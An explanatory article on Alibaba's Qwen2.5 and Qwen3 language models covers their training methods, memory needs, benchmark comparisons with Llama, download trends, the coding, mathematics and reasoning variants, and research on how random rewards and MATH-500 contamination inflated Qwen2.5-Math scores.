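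Two stages of reinforcement learning followed. In the offline stage, the partly trained model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following, where it is possible to check an answer. The team paired answers that passed with answers that failed, about 150,000 pairs in all, and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a question x with a good answer y⁺ and a bad one y⁻, DPO minimises

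loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability from the model before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one than it was before this stage. The stage is offline because the answers are fixed before training starts.

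The online stage dealt with qualities that are harder to check, such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on preferences from people and from automated labelling. The language model then wrote eight answers to each question, the reward model scored them, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, turned the scores into a training signal:

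Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

If four answers score 1 and four score 0, the good ones get +1 and the bad ones −1, and training makes the good ones more likely. If all eight score the same, there is nothing to learn from the question. So the team started with the questions whose answers varied most in score.

### How much memory each size needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The 7B model has 7.61 billion parameters, so it should take 7.61 × 2 = 15.2 gigabytes in its original 16-bit form and 7.61 × 0.5 = 3.8 gigabytes at 4 bits. Qwen's speed benchmark includes memory measurements for comparison, taken on 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chips with almost no input text.

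| Model | Bits | Calculated (GB) | Measured (GB) | Fits on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.97 | A phone |
| 0.5B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | A phone |
| 7B | 16 | 15.2 | 14.4 | A 24 GB gaming card |
| 7B | 4 | 3.8 | 5.5 | An 8 GB gaming card or an ordinary laptop |
| 72B | 16 | 145.4 | 136.2 | Two 80 GB data-centre chips |
| 72B | 4 | 36.4 | 39.9 | One 80 GB chip, or a 48 GB workstation card for short texts |

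The 16-bit measurements are slightly low, probably because the benchmark counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, which is 7% more than a billion. The 4-bit ones are high because the usual methods compress the layers and leave the embedding tables at 16 bits. In the 7B model those tables hold about 1.1 billion parameters and take up 2.2 gigabytes. Quantization therefore shrinks small models less than you would expect from the simple sum. The 0.5B model shrinks by only half, although its compressed layers shrink by about three quarters.

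Long inputs need more room. The stored keys and values take

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × 2 bytes

for each token, or about 57 kilobytes in the 7B model. An input of 30,720 tokens with a reply of 2,048 therefore adds 1.9 gigabytes. Without grouped-query attention it would add 13. Qwen measured a total increase of 5.6 gigabytes at that length, so most of the increase must be temporary working space. It is enough to push the 4-bit 7B model to 11.1 gigabytes, too much for an 8 GB card, and the 16-bit 72B model from two chips to three.

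Quantization can also make a model faster. The chip has to read all the weights from memory to produce each token, and smaller weights take less time to read. In vLLM, the 7B model generated 84 tokens a second at 16 bits and 154 at 4 bits. With Hugging Face's more general Transformers library, the speed rose only from 40 to 43.

The quality lost to compression depends on the model's size. Qwen's *Performance of Quantized Models* gives results for Qwen2, the previous generation. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen2-72B-Instruct went from 81.3 to 81.2 with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell from 66.9 to 64.1. If Qwen2.5 behaves similarly, someone with a 48 GB card can run the compressed 72B model with very little loss, while someone with an 8 GB card must accept a drop of a few points to run a 7B model.

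### One release, dozens of repositories

Each version of a model has its own repository on Hugging Face, so seven sizes in base and instruct versions make 14 repositories. The team also published each instruct model in four other versions: GPTQ at 8 bits, GPTQ at 4 bits, AWQ (another 4-bit method) and GGUF. These add 28 repositories, for a total of 42, not counting conversions by people outside Alibaba. Qwen's README also points to copies in MLX, a format for Apple's chips. The team counts over 100 models across Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle, which presumably includes the coding and mathematics versions.

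Some repositories hold several versions of a model. Qwen's GGUF page for the 1.5B instruct model offers files ranging from 753 megabytes, at a nominal 2 bits per parameter, to 3.56 gigabytes, at 16 bits. The largest file is bigger than 1.54 billion parameters should need by about half a gigabyte, the size of a second copy of the shared embedding table.

Software for running models reproduces this structure. Xinference, for example, has a separate entry for each combination of format and size of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The user chooses a size, a format and a level of compression, and the program downloads the matching repository. A developer who compares three versions of the 7B model before choosing one therefore adds to three download counts.

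These extra copies make the family look larger than seven trained networks, but they explain little of the download total. All seven instruct models appear in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists in their original 16-bit form, with 508 million downloads between them, including 309 million for the 1.5B and 7B models. The lists contain no official quantized copy of a Qwen2.5 text model.

### How Qwen2.5 compared with Llama 3

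When Qwen2.5 came out, the obvious models to beat were Meta's Llama 3.1 series, released two months earlier in sizes of 8B, 70B and 405B. The Qwen team published these scores for the instruct versions:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.3 | 48.3 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.5 | 51.9 | 83.1 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
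| HumanEval (short programs) | 84.8 | 72.6 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (newer programming problems) | 28.7 | 8.3 | 55.5 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.2 | 75.9 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| Arena-Hard (chat, graded by a model) | 52.0 | 27.8 | 81.2 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

On these benchmarks, Qwen2.5's lead over Llama models of similar size was widest in chat, followed by mathematics and the newer programming problems. The team had added specialised data for both mathematics and programming. Across all 14 benchmarks in Qwen's comparison, the 72B model beat Llama's 405B model on eight and lost on six, though it had less than a fifth of the parameters. The 1.5B instruct model scored 55.2 on MATH, above the 8B Llama, but was far behind it on knowledge (32.4 on MMLU-Pro) and following instructions (42.5 on IFEval).

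The mid-sized Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct outscored the older Qwen2-72B-Instruct by 69.0 to 64.4 on MMLU-Pro and by 83.1 to 69.0 on MATH. At 4 bits the 32B model takes 19 gigabytes, so within three months users could get the older model's level of performance from one gaming card instead of the two data-centre chips it needed at full precision.

These are the developer's own numbers, and the chat result in particular looks generous. Arena-Hard, which put Qwen2.5-72B 12 points ahead of Llama 405B, uses a language model as the judge. That lead did not show up on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Lambert and Brand find that, after correcting the ratings for style, no Chinese open model passed the best American one there until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, three months after Qwen2.5-72B came out.

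Independent tests do support the broader claim that it was among the best models of its time. Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* page ranks it sixth of 75 models at release on an index that combines many benchmarks. That put it level with a closed OpenAI model from August 2024 and a closed Google model from September. On the hardest MATH problems it scored 63%, against 53% for the OpenAI model and 62% for Google's.

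DeepSeek-V3 overtook Qwen2.5-72B before the end of 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, followed in January 2025. In April the Qwen team's Qwen3-32B beat the 72B model on most benchmarks with less than half the parameters. Later open models such as Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B are much stronger. Epoch AI now ranks Qwen2.5-72B 173rd of 248, with an index score of 127, compared with 173 for the leading model.

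### Why people still download the small models

Qwen3 brought direct replacements for the two most popular Qwen2.5 text models. By 23 May 2026, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 175 million downloads and Qwen3-1.7B had 39.4 million. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million and Qwen3-8B had 63.0 million. The older models came out seven months earlier, which accounts for some of the difference. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also averaged more downloads per month on the site, about 6.7 million against 4.9 million for Qwen3-8B.

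Much of the 1.5B model's download total seems to date from its first weeks. On 11 October 2024, 22 days after the release, Clausss asked about the download count on the model's Hugging Face page in a post titled *this model have 50m download?*, but nobody replied. Analytics Vidhya's *Top 12 Open Source Models on HuggingFace in 2024* lists 94.2 million downloads and 223 likes for the model. A post on Hugging Face named it the most downloaded open model of 2024.

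Lambert and Brand's filter must have removed most of this model's early traffic as anomalous, since it left only 97 million downloads for all Chinese models through February 2025. A few automated systems repeatedly requesting the model would explain both the size of the burst and the small number of likes, but no one has identified any.

On 1 October 2025 the 1.5B model was the most downloaded large language model on Hugging Face and made up 20% of Alibaba's downloads (Hugging Face, 2025). The article's percentages imply about 850 million downloads for Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies in its top 50, and roughly 750 million for Alibaba alone, which puts the 1.5B model at about 150 million. If the May 2026 figure of 175 million is also an unfiltered count, the model gained only about 25 million downloads in those eight months, or about 3 million a month.

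DEV.co, a software company, reproduces a much higher figure from the model's page, 11.5 million downloads in 30 days. The listing is undated, but it shows 763 likes for the model, so it comes from well after the 2024 burst. Downloads may vary widely from month to month, or Hugging Face may have revised its running total. On either figure, the model was still getting millions of requests a month long after its launch, but the 175 million figure is a poor guide to its popularity in 2026.

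Some downloads come from people copying example code. The quickstart guide for vLLM 0.8.2, from March 2025, starts its server with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so anyone who copies the command downloads that model. Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement used the 7B model in its sample code for both Transformers and vLLM. Example code tends to stay in use after newer models come out, because people paste it into tutorials, course notes and test scripts that they seldom revisit. The number of downloads from such copies is unknown.

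Academics also use Qwen2.5 heavily, according to Interconnects AI. A researcher who wants to compare a new training method with published results has to start from the same model as the earlier papers, even when a better one exists. Companies that fine-tuned Qwen2.5 often still need it too, because many fine-tuned versions are adapters, small files that hold only the changes and don't work without the original model. Both groups probably account for steady downloads, though neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba has published a breakdown.

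People may choose Qwen2.5 over the newer Qwen3 because of how the models answer. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B write out their reasoning unless the user turns that off, which is inconvenient in software that expects a short reply. When the Qwen team separated the reasoning and non-reasoning modes in mid-2025, it released an instruct-only version of the 4B model but not of the 1.7B or the 8B. Memory and licensing don't explain the choice, since Qwen3-1.7B needs only slightly more memory than Qwen2.5-1.5B and both have Apache 2.0 licences.

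Downloads of Qwen3's 4B model fit this explanation. The instruct-only version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was downloaded 44.5 million times in under ten months, while the original hybrid took almost thirteen months to reach 46.3 million. But the newer version probably also gained downloads because it was better and came out when Qwen's traffic was growing fast, so the comparison can't show how many people stayed with Qwen2.5 to avoid written reasoning.

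## The coding, mathematics and reasoning models

The Qwen team makes a specialist model by continuing the training of a general one. For code and mathematics, it trained the Qwen2.5 base models on at least a trillion more tokens from the relevant field, then taught them to follow instructions in that field. The specialist models keep the general models' architecture, so software that runs Qwen2.5 can usually run them too.

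### Qwen2.5-Coder

*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes six model sizes, from 0.5B to 32B, each trained on about 5.5 trillion additional tokens. The code came from public GitHub repositories in 92 programming languages. The team added tutorials and documentation from the web, as well as programs written by an earlier Qwen coding model, keeping only the programs that ran.

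To choose the mixture, the team compared three blends on the 7B model. Trained only on code, the model scored 10.3 on MATH and 42.8 on MMLU. The team adopted a blend of 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics, which scored 33.2 and 62.9. Hui and colleagues write that it outperformed even the blends with more code, but that is true only of the average over seven benchmarks. Pure code scored slightly higher on the two coding measures, by 49.8 to 48.3 and 40.3 to 38.3, but much lower on the others.

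Programmers often type in the middle of a file, but a model trained only on ordinary next-token prediction uses the code before the cursor and doesn't use the code after it. Fill-in-the-middle training solves this by rearranging the text. The team cut a piece out of a file and moved it to the end, with special tokens to mark the code before the gap, the code after it and the missing piece. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it has the code on both sides of the gap as context when it generates the missing piece.

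The team first trained the models this way on single files of up to 8,192 tokens, using 5.2 trillion tokens in total. It then used about 300 billion tokens of longer samples, each up to 32,768 tokens, that joined several files from one repository and had the gap in the last file. For the instruct versions, it ran self-contained programs against automatically generated tests and used the results for direct preference optimization, a method it also used for the general models.

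The base models' scores show what each size is good for:

| Model | HumanEval (write a function) | HumanEval-FIM (fill in a line) | CrossCodeEval (complete code using other files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 28.0 | 77.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 43.9 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.4 | 85.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.6 | 86.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 64.0 | 87.7 | 55.4 |
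| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 65.9 | 88.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54.9 | 86.2 | 48.8 |

Size matters much less for filling in a line than for writing a whole function. The 1.5B model scores within five points of the 32B at filling in lines but trails it by 22 at writing functions. A small model running on the programmer's own laptop is therefore a sensible choice for autocompletion, where suggestions have to appear almost at once. The 7B model matched or beat DeepSeek's older 33B model on all three tests, but scored 45.8 to the DeepSeek model's 49.1 on BigCodeBench, a harder test of using software libraries. The team claimed that the 32B instruct model, released in November 2024, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at coding.

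### Qwen2.5-Math

The mathematics models come in three sizes, 1.5B, 7B and 72B. The Qwen team thought general models were weak at mathematics because they saw too little of it in pretraining, so it used its own models to write more. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Qwen2-72B-Instruct extracted questions and answers from mathematical documents and wrote new ones. The team combined these with text from the web into a collection of 700 billion tokens and trained Qwen2-Math on it. The largest Qwen2-Math model then wrote more material. With that and additional web pages, books and code, the collection grew to over a trillion tokens, which the team used to train Qwen2.5-Math.

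The team also trained a reward model to grade solutions. They started with a mathematics model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. The training data had 618,000 problems with six attempted solutions each, and a solution counted as good if its final answer was right. For each problem, training compared every good solution with every bad one and adjusted the model to score the good one higher.

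In reinforcement learning, the team combined this score with a direct check of the answer:

r = σ(0.5m) + v − 1

Here m is the reward model's score, which σ again turns into a value between 0 and 1, and v is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. The reward model's score therefore affects how solutions rank within each group, but a wrong solution never ranks above a right one, however convincing it is. The team used only the 66,000 problems that its models had solved two to five times in eight attempts, leaving out those too easy or too hard for the models to learn from.

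Models often reason correctly but make arithmetic errors, so the team included training examples in which the model writes a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the model continues from the result.

| Instruct model | MATH | MATH with Python | OlympiadBench | OlympiadBench with Python | OlympiadBench with Python, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75.8 | 79.9 | 38.1 | 49.2 | 59.3 |
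| 7B | 83.6 | 85.2 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 85.9 | 88.1 | 49.0 | 60.6 | 65.9 |

In the last column, the model wrote eight solutions and the reward model picked one. GPT-4o scored 81.1 on MATH and 43.3 on OlympiadBench without tools. The 7B model scored about eight points higher on MATH than the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Python raised scores far more on OlympiadBench than on MATH, with the 7B model gaining 14 points on OlympiadBench.

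### QwQ-32B

The Qwen team trained the mathematics models on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning. QwQ-32B, released in March 2025 after a preview in November 2024, writes much longer chains of reasoning. It checks its work and often starts again before it answers.

The team taught it to do this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checked the model's answers. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it ran the model's code against tests. The program didn't check the reasoning, but if going back over a step leads to more right answers, training makes the model do it more often. According to Alibaba Cloud, further training improved how well QwQ followed instructions and used tools.

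The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the Qwen team's claim that QwQ-32B performed comparably to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of them for each token, while QwQ uses all of its 32 billion, so the two need similar amounts of computation per token. QwQ needs much less memory, however. Compressed copies took from 17.2 to 34.8 gigabytes, and the smallest fits on a 24 GB gaming card, while R1's weights would take about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

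QwQ had no successor under that name, since Qwen3 brought written reasoning into the general models a month later.

### Qwen3-Coder

The Qwen team built Qwen2.5-Coder mainly to complete code or write it on request. They designed Qwen3-Coder, released in July 2025, to be an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. To fix a bug, for example, an agent reads the project's files, changes some of them, runs the tests, looks at the errors and tries again.

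The larger version has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. The Decoder's *Qwen3 Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date* reports that it was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, and that the team used Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite the data. The context window grew to about 256,000 tokens, enough to hold a good part of a software project.

Reinforcement learning is harder to run for agents than for mathematics. Checking a numerical answer takes an instant, but an agent needs a working copy of a project, with tools it can use and break, for every attempt. Qwen describes a system on Alibaba Cloud that ran 20,000 of these environments in parallel. The team looked for tasks that were hard to solve but easy to check, and found that training on them also made the model better at other tasks.

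*Qwen3's Agentic Advance* reports that Qwen3-Coder beat two other large Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, on each of 13 benchmarks of agent skills, and beat Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on six. One of the 13 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. The Qwen team also released Qwen Code, a command-line program for using the model, which it adapted from Google's Gemini CLI, as Willison noted.

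By late 2026 the specialists of 2024 and 2025 are far behind the best open-weight models, which are themselves some months behind the leading closed ones. Agent training has also spread to smaller Qwen models. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters but only 3 billion active, and the team designed it for coding agents and local use. In April 2026 the team presented Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has no "Coder" in its name, under the title "Agentic coding power, now open to all", as cited in *AgentOmnia* (2026).

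### Random rewards that raised scores

Academics studying RLVR usually started with the 7B base model of Qwen2.5-Math, because it was small and open and it improved a great deal under this training. In 2025, researchers found that the model improved under almost any version of RLVR.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the model for 300 steps with GRPO, which the Qwen team had also used, and changed only the reward rule. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. It had scored 49.4% before this training.

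| Reward | An answer earned a point if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | It was correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contained an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct grading. The general Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 did not, and mostly stayed level or got worse under random or incorrect rewards. Two weeks earlier, co-author Nathan Lambert had reported a smaller gain of 15.8 points from random rewards in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, so the exact figures depend on the setup.

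Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. The model did this in 65% of its answers, although it had no interpreter and had to predict the code's output. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%.

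They then tried to change the habit directly. Making the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When the researchers rewarded correctly formatted answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. On MATH-500, however, the gain from incorrect labels persisted under a similar ban, so the habit can't be the whole explanation.

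A coin flip contains no information, so it is odd that it strengthens any habit. Shao and colleagues blame a safety limit in GRPO called clipping, which keeps each update small. With a typical limit of 20%, it works like this:

1. If training has already raised a token's probability by more than 20%, GRPO ignores further rewards for it but still applies penalties. This pulls the token back down.
2. If training has lowered the probability by more than 20%, GRPO ignores further penalties but still applies rewards. This pulls the token back up.
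3. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02. Only the upward pull can ever act on it.

Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

### Did the training data contain the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that random rewards brought out what models had memorized. They gave models the first 60% of each benchmark question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

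| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the partial MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama, even though the questions can't be solved without the missing text. The effect disappeared on AIME 2025 and the new LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen models. These results are strong evidence that the training data contained many of the MATH-500 questions, probably with solutions.

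The Qwen team had tried to keep test questions out of its training data. It removed training texts that shared a run of 13 words with a test question if the longest sequence common to both was also long enough relative to the text. It even dropped problems from MATH's official training set that differed from a test question only in a number or two. Wu and colleagues' results mean that the filter missed a lot, but they don't suggest that anyone included the test on purpose, since benchmark questions are all over the web.

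Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps to test whether random rewards work without memorised questions. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. The researchers concluded that contamination explained the earlier result, rather than a tendency to write code or general mathematical ability.

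The arithmetic test is less decisive than the completion test. Long calculations with awkward decimals are unlike most MATH problems, and writing Python helps little with them if no interpreter runs it. A model that owed its MATH-500 gains to the coding habit might therefore fail the arithmetic test too. Lambert suggested an explanation between the two, that Qwen may have trained on near-copies of the test questions with different numbers, perhaps with worked solutions in code. Shao and colleagues had found that the model still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in a question, but stopped using code when they retold the question as a different story.

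### A low starting score and later studies

Part of the gain may not have been a real improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to how a question is presented. The same research group found in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that irrelevant text in the prompt could raise its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several RLVR papers. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

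Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. They also calculate that clipping alone provides too weak a signal to teach a model anything and mainly makes it more confident in what it already does. Some of their models were distilled, or trained on a stronger model's outputs, so their results may not contradict the failures that Shao and colleagues saw in ordinary Llama models.

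In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the network. After training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. The researchers traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there. Qwen3-8B completed partial questions much as Qwen2.5-Math did, so the problem probably continued beyond Qwen2.5.

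But their method assumes part of what they wanted to prove, because they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two main test sets because scores on it rose sharply under spurious rewards, but Wu and colleagues had found almost no memorised questions in it.

Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. They now present clipping as the main explanation, treat the coding habit as one example of what it can amplify, and accept that the gains need not reflect any improvement in ability. On that view, random rewards could strengthen both memory and the coding habit, so the two explanations are compatible. The contamination of MATH-500 is well established, but how much of the 21.4-point gain it explains is still unknown. Alibaba researchers co-wrote both the Chen and Yan papers.

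### Benchmark scores and Qwen's popularity

These findings weaken the argument that developers chose Qwen because it was better, at least where that argument rests on MATH scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat Llama 3.1 8B on MATH by about 24 points, but its base model could complete a fifth of the MATH-500 questions from memory, so the true gap is probably smaller. It is unlikely to be zero, because Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen models did well on problems written after their release. None of these studies tested coding, where Qwen2.5 had a large lead over Llama on newer problems too.

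Published scores may explain some of Qwen's early adoption, even where they overstated the models' ability. Developers comparing models in late 2024 could see those scores, but the studies of random rewards and contamination only came out in mid-2025.

Benchmark scores are not very useful for explaining which Qwen models people download. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has more downloads than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though it scored 20 points lower on MATH.

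## Qwen3: one family with and without written reasoning

In early 2025, a developer who wanted quick replies to easy questions and long written reasoning on hard ones had to run two Qwen models, such as Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. Qwen3 combined both behaviours in one set of weights. In thinking mode, the default, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In non-thinking mode, it answers straight away. Users can switch modes from one message to the next.

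Alibaba (2025) released eight models on 29 April 2025 and suggested them for phones, smart glasses, self-driving cars and robots. All eight have Apache 2.0 licences.

| Model | Layers | Query heads / key-value heads | Context window (tokens) | Main method of instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28 | 16 / 8 | 32,768 | Distillation |
| 1.7B | 28 | 16 / 8 | 32,768 | Distillation |
| 4B | 36 | 32 / 8 | 131,072 | Distillation |
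| 8B | 36 | 32 / 8 | 131,072 | Distillation |
| 14B | 40 | 40 / 8 | 131,072 | Distillation |
| 32B | 64 | 64 / 8 | 131,072 | Four stages |
| 30B-A3B | 48 | 32 / 4 | 131,072 | Distillation |
| 235B-A22B | 94 | 64 / 4 | 131,072 | Four stages |

The dense models closely resemble Qwen2.5. The team removed the attention biases that had set the first Qwen apart from Llama, and added QK-Norm, which rescales each query and key before the model compares them. Without it, a few very large values can dominate the comparison and make training unstable.

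The smallest models also store more keys and values than before. Qwen2.5-1.5B keeps 2 sets per layer and Qwen3-1.7B keeps 8, in the same number of layers. A full context of 32,768 tokens therefore takes about 3.8 gigabytes in the newer model, compared with 0.9 in the older one. The two models need similar amounts of memory on short texts, but the newer one needs more for written reasoning, which is usually long.

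### What a mixture-of-experts model stores and computes

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in total. In each layer, a gate picks 8 experts for each token, so a token passes through 384 experts altogether. Two neighbouring tokens can pass through quite different sets of experts.

The parameter counts on Qwen's model card are enough to work out how large the experts are. If E is the number of parameters in all the experts and S is the number in everything else, such as the attention layers and embedding tables, then

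E + S = 30.5 billion

E/16 + S = 3.3 billion

This gives about 29.0 billion for E and 1.5 billion for S. Each expert is a small network of about 4.7 million parameters. The model processes each token with 1.8 billion expert parameters and the 1.5 billion parameters that every token uses.

The model still has to store all its experts, because the next token may need any of them. LM Studio's *qwen3-30b-a3b* page lists 17 gigabytes as the minimum memory to run the model on a personal computer, which is enough only for a compressed copy. Willison, in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, first wrote that having few active parameters reduces the memory a model needs, then corrected himself. In July, he passed on an estimate from VentureBeat that an updated 235B-A22B needs 88 gigabytes of graphics memory, though its files take up 438. That amount could be enough only if most of the experts stayed in the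 computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

The 30B-A3B model is faster than the dense 32B because a chip reads less data to produce each token, about 6.6 gigabytes of 16-bit weights instead of 65. The advantage shrinks on a busy server, where different users' tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, 64 tokens processed together would use about 98% of the experts in each layer.

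The gate can also fail during training. If it favours a few experts early on, those get most of the practice and the rest learn little. Developers usually add a penalty of the form

penalty = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the traffic that goes to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the gate gives it. The penalty falls as the traffic evens out. Qwen3's version measures the balance over the whole training batch instead of the small portion on each chip. A portion may contain nothing but computer code, and spreading that evenly would force every expert to learn code. Measured over the whole batch, some experts can specialise in it as long as others take the rest. Earlier Qwen MoE models also had shared experts that processed every token, and the team dropped these from Qwen3.

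*Qwen3 Technical Report* compares the base version of 30B-A3B with the dense 14B model, which had the same training data. The MoE model scored higher on 10 of 15 benchmarks, mostly by small margins, while using about a fifth as many parameters per token. It also beat the older Qwen2.5-32B on 8 of the 15. A user with enough memory therefore gets roughly the quality of a 14B model at a speed closer to that of a 3B model.

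### Three stages of pretraining

The team doubled the training data again, from 18 trillion tokens to 36 trillion, and extended it to 119 languages and dialects. Much of the new text came from earlier Qwen models. A version of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images, extracted text from a large collection of PDF documents, and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up, adding trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions wrote trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, and code.

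The team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety. It could then choose the training mixture document by document, rather than setting a proportion for each source as developers more often do. It trained many small models on different selections to find a good mixture.

Pretraining had three stages:

1. **General.** The models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, to learn language and general knowledge.
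2. **Reasoning.** They trained on about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with a larger share of science, mathematics, code and synthetic text. The team lowered the learning rate faster in this stage, so the models made progressively smaller adjustments on the best data.
3. **Long context.** They trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768. Three quarters of this material consisted of texts longer than 16,384 tokens. To reach 131,072 tokens when running the models, the team used the same techniques as for Qwen2.5.

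Even the smallest model, the 0.6B, went through all of this. It had about 60,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,100 for the 32B. Training a small model for so long is expensive for its size, but Alibaba pays only once, and every user gets a better model that runs no slower.

In the Qwen team's own tests, the dense Qwen3 base models from 1.7B up performed about as well as the next larger Qwen2.5 models, but the 0.6B fell short of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of 15 benchmarks and lost on five, including two tests of general knowledge and two of knowledge in other languages. Its largest gains were in coding and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. More training improved reasoning and coding more than it made up for the smaller model's lower capacity to store facts.

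### Four stages of post-training

Only the largest dense model, 32B, and the largest mixture-of-experts model, 235B-A22B, went through the full process for turning a base model into a Qwen3 chat model.

The first reasoning examples came from problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had a known answer or a set of tests. The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to filter out questions that were hard to check or that it could answer correctly without written reasoning. QwQ-32B then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that were wrong or repetitive, seemed to be guesses, switched languages, or reached a conclusion that didn't match the reasoning. Human annotators checked the problems that QwQ kept failing. The team kept this stage short so that the model would learn the pattern of long reasoning without becoming too fixed in QwQ's way of doing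 it.

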